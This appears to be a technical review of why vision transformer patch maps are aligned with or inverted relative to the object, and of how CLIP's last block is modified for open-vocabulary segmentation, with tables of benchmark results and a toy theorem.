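$A$ also does not measure the size of the gap, so an image in which the object leads slightly counts as much as one in which it leads by a wide margin. The middle band is therefore ambiguous, because it would include both a model with flat maps and a model whose maps are sharply aligned for half the images and sharply inverted for the other half.

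For models whose output map reads only the class token, Schaffer and colleagues decode the second-to-last block, since the loss does not constrain the final image tokens. For DINOv2, they decode the last layer, because its classification head takes the class token joined to the average of the final image tokens, so training does shape those tokens. To decode one image token in DINOv2, they put it in the class token's place and leave the average unchanged.

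Schaffer and colleagues varied both choices, and no model changed category in either test. They trained new DINOv2 heads that read only the class token, and $A$ moved by at most 5.1 percentage points. They also decoded the last block of all the other models, which often weakened the pattern (CLIP-B/16 went from 2.0% to 14.3%, and one ViT-B/16 classifier from 98.4% to 88.0%).

### Accurate classifiers with inverted maps

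The images came from PartImageNet++, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Annotators outlined the object parts by hand to avoid bias from other models (*PartImageNet++ Dataset*, 2026). Schaffer and colleagues tested 25 classifiers on these images. Nineteen were aligned (13 of them with a share of 97.5% or more), two were unexplainable, and four were inverted. The table lists a selection.

| Classifier | Share $A$ | Accuracy on the same images |
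|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware training | 14.4% | 89.1% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

The inverted models classify about as well as the aligned ones, so inversion doesn't mean the classifier has failed. DeiT is a family of vision transformers trained with heavy image augmentation. Its small and base versions are at opposite extremes, so the training recipe alone doesn't determine whether a model is aligned or inverted.

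Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It minimises the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the weights $w$:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, found that sharpness-aware minimization raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 74.6% to 79.9%, and that the attention maps looked easier to interpret. The patch readout of a model trained this way nevertheless points away from the object. The optimiser may not be the cause, because these models also used weaker augmentation than the standard classifiers in the comparison. Training two models that differ only in the optimiser would show whether it is responsible.

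Object tokens could score lower than background tokens only because their vectors are longer. The logits of the inverted classifiers are mostly negative, and a longer vector makes a negative logit more negative. Schaffer and colleagues therefore replaced the logits with cosine similarities, which do not depend on vector length. In DeiT-S/16, the average cosine with the true class was −0.23 for object tokens and −0.02 for background tokens, and $A$ stayed at 1.3%. In the sharpness-aware ViT-B/16, the averages were −0.35 and −0.30, with $A$ at 8.4%. Object and background tokens also had similar lengths.

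The check doesn't remove another possible offset. Adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits of a token changes $S$ but not the token's class probabilities. Suppose an object token scores −10 for dog and −15 for every other class, while a background token scores −8 for every class. Only the object token favours dog, yet the map counts as inverted. Subtracting each token's average logit before comparing tokens would remove this offset. Schaffer and colleagues don't report that version, so some of the inverted classifiers may look less strange after the correction.

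### Differences between classes, layers and measures

For DINOv2-L/14, a share near the middle combines two patterns, which appeared when Schaffer and colleagues separated the results for animals from those for all other classes. In the second-to-last layer, the results for animals were inverted and those for the other classes were unexplainable. In the last layer, the results for animals were unexplainable and those for the other classes were aligned. A researcher who checked the readout on photographs of furniture and then applied it to dogs could get the direction wrong.

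Registers do not explain the differences between DINOv2 models. Registers are extra learned tokens where the network can store information about the whole image, which it otherwise tends to put in background tokens. Adding them made maps more aligned in the largest DINOv2 model, raising $A$ from 75.6% to 96.8%, but less aligned in DINOv2-L/14, where $A$ fell from 63.5% to 41.1%.

The direction develops gradually with depth. In the first layers of ViT-B/16, the object and background scores were about equal, and the maps became more aligned from layer to layer. A 12-layer CLIP model also started with no clear direction, but its maps became more inverted. A weak map from an early layer is therefore a poor guide to the final direction.

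Ordinary classifiers are about 98% aligned by Schaffer and colleagues' measure, but they score much worse on another. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* compares each image token with the class token instead of a class label, and checks whether the most similar patch lies inside the object's bounding box. That patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet.

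Both results can be true. The class token has components that the class matrix maps to zero, and background tokens may share those. The top patch can also be in the background even when object patches score much higher on average, for example if ten object patches score 5 each and, of ninety background patches, one scores 6 and the rest score 1.

The same paper attributes the misplaced peaks to the combination of labels that describe only the whole image and attention that can carry object information anywhere. Restricting attention to local windows in every layer of a small model raised the share of images with the top patch inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. This is evidence that long-range attention affects where the peak falls. These two causes can't explain inversion in Schaffer and colleagues' sense, however, because the aligned classifiers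 also have image-level labels and unrestricted attention.

### Contrastive models

All 26 contrastive models in Schaffer and colleagues' main comparison were inverted. $A$ was 2.3% for CLIP-B/32, 2.0% for CLIP-B/16 and 4.3% for CLIP-L/14. Li, Wang and colleagues had already reported inverted CLIP maps in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), and several later groups changed CLIP's last attention layer to correct them.

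*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. It decoded CLIP's final image tokens and subtracted the average score outside an object's box from the average score inside it. The difference was −0.042 for ViT-B/16 and −0.048 for ViT-L/14, so patches outside the box scored higher on average. The highest-scoring patch lay inside the box for only 19.9% of objects with ViT-B/16 and 14.0% with ViT-L/14.

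The softmax in CLIP's loss, which ties together all the comparisons in a batch, was a plausible cause of the inversion. SigLIP replaces it with a separate yes-or-no judgement for each image-text pair. The original SigLIP models have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 version with one on 400 million image-text pairs. Its share was 22.5%, which still counts as inverted, so inversion does not require the softmax.

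The softmax may well make inversion stronger, though. The SigLIP model was trained on each pair 32 times, for a total of about 13 billion samples. An OpenCLIP model with the same architecture, data and number of samples had a share of 5.7%, 17 points lower than the SigLIP model's. The two runs may differ in their optimiser settings as well as their loss, so this gap is only a rough estimate of the softmax's effect.

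More training does not fix the problem either. Across 29 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, $A$ ranged from 2.0% to 13.8%. Schaffer and colleagues see a trend towards stronger inversion with more data and longer training. The ViT-B/16 models fit this trend well, with $A$ falling from 13.8% with the least data and training to 2.2% with the most. But the trend is uneven in other models. In the ViT-L/14 models trained on 400 million pairs, $A$ fell from 6.1% to 5.2% and then rose to 7.7% as training got longer.

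*CLIP Tricks You* (Lee and Choi, 2026) attributes the problem partly to CLIP's text encoder. It found that the encoder's final token, which represents the whole sentence, puts 68% of its attention on the start-of-sentence marker and only 14% on the words that describe the object. A text vector with little content might well match the wrong patches. But DeiT-S/16 has no text encoder and its maps are also inverted, so a poor text vector could at most be one of several causes.

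### Objects implanted in noise

Real models differ in too many ways for us to tell what determines the direction by comparing them, so Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images that they fully controlled. Each image is a 20 by 20 square of random colour noise with an 8 by 8 object at a random position. The models have 12 blocks, 100 image tokens and vectors of 24 numbers.

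For the classifiers, there are 10 or 20 classes, and each object is its class's average pattern plus random variation. The contrastive models have no classes, and a shared random vector generates both the object and a second vector that serves as the caption. In both tasks the background is independent of the object, so except in patches on the object's edge, information about the object can reach a background token only through attention.

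The setting that mattered most was the object-to-background noise ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of the object's pixel values}}{\text{average variance of the background's pixel values}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the background varies more strongly than the object, and a ratio above 1 means the opposite. When the ratio is near 1, the two vary about equally, and the object is hardest to tell from its surroundings. Schaffer and colleagues trained three copies of each configuration from different random seeds. After excluding 11 contrastive runs that failed to converge, they had 198 classifiers and 232 contrastive models.

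| Ratio | Most classifiers | Most contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1 | aligned | inverted |
| Near 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| Far above 1 | inverted | inverted |

Contrastive models tended to be unexplainable between the extremes and the middle. The pattern held when Schaffer and colleagues gave each class its own kind of variation, and when they cut the contrastive models to 6 blocks.

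So the training task alone doesn't determine whether the maps are aligned or inverted. With the right data, classifiers can produce inverted maps and contrastive training can produce aligned ones. Performance doesn't explain the differences, because models trained on the same task did about equally well. Almost all the classifiers approached 100% accuracy at ratios far from 1, on both the aligned and inverted sides.

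The data do not fully determine whether a model is aligned, inverted or unexplainable. In one contrastive configuration, each of the three seeds gave a different result. In another, with a ratio close to 1, one of the three seeds gave an inverted model, although most models at that ratio were aligned. Some synthetic classifiers also split by class, with one cluster of classes aligned and another inverted, much like the animals in DINOv2-L/14.

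The implications for photographs are less clear. Unlike the synthetic background, which is unrelated to anything, grass behind a cow is related to the cow, and Schaffer and colleagues did not estimate the ratio for real images. The experiments show that data and chance can reverse the map, but they don't identify which property of CLIP's training data, if any, reverses CLIP's maps.

### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

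The synthetic models don't settle whether an inverted map is a slightly worse solution that training happens to get stuck in. Schaffer and colleagues rule this out for a toy problem small enough to solve exactly.

The image is a row of $N$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$. One randomly chosen position holds the object, and every other position holds background noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. An object of class $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and class $i$ occurs with probability $\pi_i$. All the distributions are Gaussian. For each position $n$ and class $i$, define

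$$\psi_{i,n} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{z_n}{\sigma}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{z_n-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Up to a constant factor, $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ is how much more likely the number $z_n$ is under class $i$ than under the background. It measures the evidence for class $i$ at position $n$. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions:

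$$p(i \mid z) = \text{softmax}_i\big(\log v_i + \beta_i\big), \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^N e^{\psi_{i,n}}, \qquad \beta_i = \log \pi_i - \log \sigma_i$$

A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP can compute this exactly. Each image token starts as a list containing a constant 1 followed by its evidence for each class. The class token starts as a 1 followed by zeros. The queries and keys use only the constant, so every token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value matrix multiplies everything by $(N+1)\alpha$, for an $\alpha$ we can choose, which turns the average over tokens into $\alpha$ times their sum. Attention therefore adds the same amount, $\alpha v_i$, to the class-$i$ entry of every token.

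After the residual addition, the class-$i$ entries are

$$\text{class token: } \alpha v_i, \qquad \text{image token } n\text{: } e^{\psi_{i,n}} + \alpha v_i$$

The output map divides each entry by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token the two factors of $\alpha$ cancel, which leaves the optimal logit $\log v_i + \beta_i$. Applying the same output map to an image token gives

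$$S_n = \log\!\left(v_i + \frac{e^{\psi_{i,n}}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

The token's own evidence is still divided by $\alpha$, so the sign of $\alpha$ determines whether that evidence raises or lowers the score. This is the core of the paper's Theorem 1. The class token gives the same, optimal logits for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$, but the patch map is on average aligned if $\alpha > 0$ and inverted if $\alpha \le -1$. As $|\alpha|$ goes to infinity, the differences between patches shrink to zero.

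The theorem excludes values of $\alpha$ between −1 and 0 because the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. At $\alpha = -1$, the expression in brackets is $v_i - e^{\psi_{i,n}}$, which is the evidence in all the other patches and therefore positive. With $\alpha$ closer to zero, the subtracted part could exceed $v_i$.

Suppose an image has three patches and the model has two classes, dog and cat, that are equally common and equally variable, so $\beta_i$ is the same for both and we can leave it out. The evidence for dog is 6 on the object patch and 1 on each of the two background patches, and the evidence for cat is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The sums are 8 for dog and 1.3 for cat, so the model gives dog a probability of 8/9.3, or 86%. With $\alpha = -1$, attention adds −8 to every token's dog entry, which leaves the object patch at 6 − 8 = −2 and each background patch at 1 − 8 = −7. Dividing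 by −1 gives 2 and 7, so the background patches score higher for dog than the object patch does.

| $\alpha$ | Class token, dog | Class token, cat | Object patch, dog | Each background patch, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.26 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 0.26 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The theorem concerns averages because background noise can, by chance, look more like a dog than the dog does. To handle this, the proof compares the object's value $x$ with a background value $y$. Let $D(x,y)$ be the difference between their scores, and let $L(x)$ be the likelihood of $x$ under the object's class divided by its likelihood under the background. Swapping $x$ and $y$ flips the sign of $D$, and $D$ always has the same sign as $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))$. With the rest of the image held fixed, the average difference can then take the form

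$$\frac{1}{2}\iint f_{\text{bg}}(x)\,f_{\text{bg}}(y)\,\big(L(x)-L(y)\big)\,D(x,y)\;dx\,dy$$

where $f_{\text{bg}}$ is the density of the background. The product $(L(x)-L(y))\,D(x,y)$ has the sign of $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))^2$, so the whole integral has the sign of $\alpha$. It is zero only if the class looks exactly like the background.

Real classifiers have no logarithm in their output map, but Schaffer and colleagues show that a purely linear output map picks the same classes and produces the same three kinds of map, losing only the exact probabilities.

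### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that a low loss is compatible with any of the three maps but, as Schaffer and colleagues say, it does not predict which one a real model will reach. In the toy model, weight decay, the penalty on large weights, would discourage a very large $\alpha$, but it wouldn't favor $\alpha = 1$ over $\alpha = -1$, because their weights are equal in size. The construction also needs one more number per token than there are classes. A Base model has 768 numbers per token and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a real classifier would have to fit its evidence into fewer numbers than the construction uses, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

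An inverted map can still be informative. In the toy model, the map for $\alpha = -1$ ranks the patches in exactly the reverse order of their evidence, so anyone who knows the sign can recover the correct ranking by reversing the map. Li and colleagues reversed the maps of CLIP's ViT-B/16, which raised their average overlap with the true object outlines from 18.40% to 36.13% across three datasets.

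Research on token pruning, which saves computation by discarding most image tokens before a language model processes them, also supports this. Lee and Choi pruned the CLIP tokens of a model that outlines the object described in a sentence, then measured how well its outlines overlapped with the true ones. Keeping the tokens least similar to the sentence gave an average score of 66.1, keeping random tokens gave 65.0, and keeping the most similar tokens gave 52.7. The last score is strong evidence that similarity is related to the object's position, since an uninformative ranking should do about as well as a random one. The least similar tokens did only slightly better than random ones, perhaps because the model also needs some background to find the object's edge.

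*AnchorPrune* (2026) reports a larger benefit on another task. With 32 tokens left, reversing the similarity ranking raised a model's score from 74.2 to 85.3 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. On TextVQA, which involves reading text in images, the score rose only from 53.7 to 54.2.

CLIP's final tokens also hold some information about which object they show. Liu and colleagues averaged the final tokens inside each object's box and chose the closest category name. In ViT-B/16 this was right 11.3% of the time, which is poor but well above the 1.25% expected from guessing evenly among COCO's 80 categories. A token on a dog can thus score lower for "dog" than background tokens do and still be closer to "dog" than to most other names.

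The toy model suggests mapping what each patch contributes to the class token instead of the patches' own vectors. Patch $n$ contributes $\alpha e^{\psi_{i,n}}$, and the output map divides by $\alpha$, so the contribution reads as $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ whatever $\alpha$ is. A map of these contributions is therefore aligned even when the map of the patches' own vectors is inverted. Liu and colleagues measured these contributions in the last block of CLIP's ViT-B/16. The score was 0.275 higher inside the object's box than outside it, whereas for the final tokens it was 0.042 lower.

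They also tested the parts of the last block separately to find where the readable information is lost. The tokens entering the block had a difference of −0.013. The attention layer's output, read alone, had a difference of +0.091, but adding it to the residual stream gave −0.043. These figures don't sum because each readout normalises its vector first. Replacing the MLP's output with the average over all patches left the difference at −0.046, so the MLP did not cause the loss.

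In the toy model, every token attends equally to every other, and the value vectors alone would give an aligned map. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, however, the last block's value vectors showed no difference between object and background (0.000). The object stood out only after Liu and colleagues weighted each head's values by how much the class token attended to the patch.

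## Changing the last attention layer of CLIP

In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the output of CLIP's last attention layer favoured the object, but the final image tokens did not. Several groups have tried to get usable labels for individual patches by altering the last block of a trained CLIP model without changing its weights. Their goal is semantic segmentation, giving every pixel a class name. Most treat inverted maps as a fault to repair, but Schaffer and colleagues, who found inversion in every contrastive model they compared, see no reason to expect aligned maps. Each repair removes or replaces a specific part of the last block, so it also tests how that part affects the labels.

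For one attention head, and leaving out the normalisation before it, the last block turns an image token $z_i$ into

$$y_i = z_i + W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad z_i^{\text{out}} = y_i + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(y_i))$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the usual softmax over $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}$ and $W_O$ is the matrix that follows the heads. The methods below change $A$, delete the residual term $z_i$ or skip the MLP.

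### Keeping only the patch's own value

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, made the simplest change. Their reasoning starts from the version of CLIP built on a ResNet, which ends in a single attention step. One query, computed from the average of all positions, gives each position $j$ a weight $a_j$, and a linear map $F$ follows:

$$F\Big(\sum_j a_j v_j\Big) = \sum_j a_j F(v_j)$$

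The result represents the whole image, and training aligns it with text. Since this result is a weighted average of the terms $F(v_j)$, Zhou and colleagues suppose that each term can be compared with text on its own. In the transformer version, the class token supplies the query.

The image tokens' own queries have no such support from training. Only the class token's output from the last block reaches the loss, so training tunes that block's query matrix for the class token alone. The image tokens' keys and values do matter, because the class token attends to them. Zhou and colleagues' method, MaskCLIP, therefore drops the queries and keys and gives each patch only its own value:

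$$y_i = z_i + W_O v_i$$

This amounts to isolated forwarding that starts at the last block.

To label an image, the method compares each final image token with the text vectors of all the class names and picks the closest. The standard score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), averaged over all classes. The intersection over union for one class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If a dog covers 100 pixels and the model labels 80 of them and 20 others as "dog", the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%.

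With ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP raised the mIoU from 9.0 to 21.7 on Pascal Context (59 classes) and from 4.3 to 12.5 on COCO-Stuff. Zhou and colleagues had first tried to fine-tune CLIP's encoder for segmentation, but the fine-tuned model failed on classes outside the training labels.

Smoothing the labels by averaging the predictions of patches with similar keys raised the scores to 23.9 and 13.8. Smoothing can go too far, and in one image it labelled every pixel "horse". But the gain suggests that even at this late stage, a patch benefits from information in similar patches.

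### Attention between similar patches

In 2023, three groups built this idea into the attention layer itself. Ordinary attention compares one token's query with another token's key, and the two come from different matrices. Self-self attention compares vectors from the same matrix, so that similar tokens attend to each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, used the values for this in a method called CLIP Surgery:

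$$A = \text{softmax}(s \cdot VV^\top)$$

where the rows of $V$ are the tokens' value vectors and $s$ is a scale.

Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Everything*, showed that it hardly matters whether tokens are compared by their values, keys or queries. On Pascal VOC, where unmodified CLIP scored 10.4, comparing values with values gave 41.9, keys with keys 43.9 and queries with queries 43.8. They explain the gain as clustering. When each token takes a weighted average in which similar tokens count most, tokens from the same object move towards a common mean, so an ambiguous token on a dog's flank can get its label from the rest of the dog.

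A dot product measures length as well as similarity, however. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 2 with (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away, so a long vector can attract attention from tokens that don't resemble it. Bousselham and colleagues' method, GEM, therefore scales each projected vector to length one:

$$p_i = \frac{x_iW}{\lVert x_iW\rVert}, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(p_i \cdot p_j/\tau)$$

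Here $x_i$ is a token's vector, $W$ is the query, key or value matrix, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. GEM repeats the averaging step and combines the results for all three matrices. Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023), in *SCLIP*, instead add the attention weights from two comparisons:

$$A = \text{softmax}\big(QQ^\top/\sqrt{D_h}\big) + \text{softmax}\big(KK^\top/\sqrt{D_h}\big)$$

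Each row of this matrix sums to two, which roughly doubles the attention output.

CLIP Surgery and GEM also reach further back than the last block. They leave the original network running and build a second path beside it, which starts from the token at some layer $d$ and collects the self-self attention outputs of the later layers:

$$\hat z = z_d + \sum_{\ell=d}^{L} W_O^{\ell} A_\ell^{\text{self}} V_\ell$$

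In CLIP Surgery, the values $V_\ell$ always come from the original path, so no layer receives the altered output of an earlier one.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on Pascal Context. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average background score from the average object score. The difference was −16.7 percentage points for unmodified CLIP and 29.1 when they changed the attention in the last layer alone. Changing it in several layers of the main path gave only −7.7, probably because later layers then received unfamiliar input. The second path gave 32.3, and 34.3 when it left out the MLPs. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the last layer, and the same change helps much less when later layers process its results.

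### ClearCLIP and the comparison of scores

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, go furthest in cutting down the last block. They use query-query attention and delete both the residual term and the MLP, which leaves only

$$z_i^{\text{out}} = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}^{qq}\,v_j$$

Comparing these methods is harder than it looks, because scores depend on image size, wording of the labels and treatment of the background. ClearCLIP with ViT-B/16 scores 80.9 on Pascal VOC if the test leaves out background pixels, but 51.8 if "background" counts as a class. Two comparisons avoid most of this problem because a single group ran every method. Bousselham and colleagues did so for ViT-B/16, with background as a class on VOC:

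| Method, ViT-B/16 | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 |

Lan and colleagues did the same for ViT-L/14, without background pixels:

| Method, ViT-L/14 | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 15.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
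| MaskCLIP | 30.1 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| SCLIP | 60.3 | 20.5 | 7.1 |
| ClearCLIP | 80.0 | 29.6 | 15.0 |

ClearCLIP's advantage over SCLIP is mostly limited to the larger model. With ViT-L/14, ClearCLIP averaged 34.5 over five datasets and SCLIP averaged 23.6. With ViT-B/16, ClearCLIP averaged 37.5, compared with 35.2 when Lan and colleagues ran SCLIP themselves.

In *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Bousselham and colleagues' protocol, except that they chose the background threshold that gave the best VOC score. With value-value attention in the last layer of ViT-B/16 and everything else unchanged, they reached 45.3 on VOC, 28.4 on Pascal Context and 13.2 on ADE20K. They aimed to explain the effect rather than set a record, but replacing one attention matrix still brought their VOC score within a point of GEM's.

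All these scores are low. ADE20K has 150 classes, and even at a score of 15.7, most of GEM's labels are wrong or cover the wrong area. PACL, which trains a decoder on top of CLIP to match patches with text, scored 31.4 in Bousselham and colleagues' comparison. The image tokens may therefore hold more local information than changing the last block can bring out, though PACL's decoder may also compute some of it.

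### Attention across unrelated regions

Li and colleagues attribute the inverted maps to attention that links unrelated parts of the image. As evidence, they took the token with the highest score for an object and measured how much of its attention fell on that object. In most images, the share was low with ordinary attention and high with value-value attention.

A weakness of this comparison is that the highest-scoring token in unmodified CLIP usually lies outside the object. Its low share may only mean that one background patch attends to other background patches, which would not link unrelated regions. A better test would start from patches known to lie on the object.

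Zohra and colleagues ran such a test. They suspected the softmax, which gives every patch at least a little weight, and replaced it with a function called entmax:

$$p_j = \big[(\alpha-1)s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$, and the brackets turn negative numbers into zero. The threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes the ordinary softmax, and larger values of $\alpha$ give more patches a weight of zero.

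Suppose two relevant patches have scores of 2 and 1.5, and 100 irrelevant patches have scores of 0. Softmax gives the irrelevant patches 89% of the total weight, because their small weights add up. Entmax with $\alpha = 2$ sets the threshold at 1.25, which gives the relevant patches weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and every irrelevant patch a weight of 0.

Zohra and colleagues used a milder $\alpha$ of 1.2. For patches on an object, entmax increased the attention to other patches of the same class in every case but one. They also compared it with two controls, using ordinary query-key attention in the last layer of ViT-B/16:

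| Attention weights | mIoU on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.4 |
| Softmax, with as many weights removed at random as entmax removes | 13.4 |
| Softmax with sharper weights | 19.4 |
| Entmax | 21.8 |

Removing weights at random made no difference, so the improvement depends on which patches' weights are removed. This is good evidence that attention to weakly related patches makes some of the labels wrong. The gain also grew with image size, from 8.3 points at 224 pixels to 9.9 at 448, as expected if the harm comes from many small weights.

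But stray attention can't be the whole explanation. At 448 pixels, query-key attention scored 23.3 even with entmax removing the weakest links, while using only each patch's own value scored 35.5. A likely reason for the gap, which also motivated MaskCLIP, is that training never tuned the last block's queries for image tokens, so they may give the most weight to the wrong patches.

Zohra and colleagues claim that the gain from entmax is proportional to how much attention falls outside the object's class. This is a rough tendency. Value-value attention in ViT-B/16, which already concentrates on the right patches, lost 2.8 points on VOC with entmax. But although entmax can remove low scores, it cannot correct high ones. On ADE20K, ordinary attention gained only 0.4 points while query-query attention gained 7.2, even though ordinary attention is more widely spread.

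### A dominant residual term

Lan and colleagues attribute the main problem to the residual term $z_i$. They split the sum in the last block of ViT-B/16 and evaluated each part separately on COCO-Stuff. The attention output alone scored 11.6, the residual term almost zero, and their sum 4.4. Liu and colleagues' measurements of the last block fit this pattern.

This happens because a few coordinates of the residual stream grow very large. By the last layer, the largest values were almost 90 times as high as in early layers. Suppose a dog patch has the vector (1, 0, 20) and a grass patch has (0, 1, 20), and the text vectors for "dog", "grass" and "sofa" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the patches is 0.998, and both get the label "sofa". Without the third coordinate, each would get the right label.

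Large coordinates alone don't prove this, because the final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and could shrink the large ones before the comparison with text. Deleting the residual term is a more direct test. These are Lan and colleagues' average scores for ViT-B/16 over five datasets:

| Attention in the last layer | Residual term and MLP kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
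| Query-key | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Changing the attention and removing the other two parts each help by about the same amount. Together they help more than either does alone, so neither explanation is enough by itself. Their effects partly overlap, since the combined gain of 24.9 is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 29.7.

Part of the overlap may come from the size of the attention output. When Lan and colleagues multiplied this output by a constant and kept the residual term, larger constants gave better labels. SCLIP doubles the output as a side effect of adding two attention matrices. GEM's formula divides the sum of its three outputs by two instead of three, which would also increase their size relative to the residual term. So some of the benefit credited to better attention in these methods may come from a relatively weaker residual term.

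Zohra and colleagues repeated the deletions with ordinary attention on VOC, and the two model sizes gave different results:

| Removed from the last block | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| MLP | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| Residual term | 30.4 | 8.3 |
| Both | 31.3 | 34.0 |

They conclude that the residual term is what impedes localisation. This fits the results for ViT-B/16, but in ViT-L/14 removing the residual term alone gained less than two points, and the large improvement came only when the MLP was removed too. Lan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the MLP, which normally receives the residual term as part of its input, may produce harmful output without it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the MLP is harmful in itself or only when it receives the wrong input.

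The residual stream does hold local information, since the last layer computes its value vectors from this stream and those vectors yield fairly good labels. The information must lie in directions of $z_i$ that the output map does not use. The value matrix and $W_O$ translate it into directions that the output map can use, because training fits them to do this for the class token.

Liu and colleagues found that the last block's values showed no contrast between object and background. This is compatible with MaskCLIP's success at segmentation, because Liu and colleagues' measure compares different patches' scores for one label, whereas segmentation compares different labels' scores within one patch.

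Li and colleagues found that the map for an empty text looked much like the maps for real labels, so part of each patch's score has nothing to do with the label. To reduce this noise, they subtracted the average over all labels. This made the maps clearer but could not improve segmentation, because it lowers every label's score in a patch by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

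### High-norm tokens and the class token

The rogue tokens mentioned earlier, also called high-norm tokens, often lie in plain background areas. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) tested what these tokens contain. They took one token per image, either high-norm or normal, from the largest DINOv2 model and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. Accuracy was much higher with the high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues hypothesize that large, well-trained models find patches with redundant content and use their tokens to store information about the whole image. Registers are meant to store this information instead.

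Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small set of MLP neurons produces the high norms. Moving those neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token worked about as well as training with registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that the image tokens faithfully reflect the global output in small models, but this connection breaks down as models grow. Registers may therefore clean up the maps without restoring the link between the image tokens and the global output.

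*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* traced how rogue tokens develop in DINOv2-L/14. It defines them as background tokens that receive more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object token does. In 100 images, these tokens began to attend strongly to the class token around block 13, and the attention weight reached 0.40 at block 15. Their norms rose sharply around block 17. The class token began to attend strongly to them only around blocks 18 to 20.

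This order suggests a cause but does not prove one, because the study chose the tokens based on how they ended up. The study therefore also capped the attention from image tokens to the class token in every block and spread the excess over the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

| Highest weight allowed on the class token | Average norm, rogue tokens | Average norm, object tokens |
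|---|---|---|
| No cap | 523 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 |

The steady decline is strong evidence that reading the class token helps cause the high norms in DINOv2. It isn't the only cause, because rogue tokens still had more than twice the norm of object tokens when it was blocked completely. In the largest DINOv2 model, blocking reduced the rogue norm from 478 to 53, close to that of other tokens. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, blocking reduced the rogue norm by only 18%, so reading the class token may contribute much less to high norms in CLIP.

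Segmentation scores for the same OpenCLIP model point the same way:

| Change to OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Pascal VOC | Pascal Context | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Extra register token, no retraining | 35.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| No attention from image tokens to the class token | 40.5 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 45.1 | 11.6 | 4.9 |

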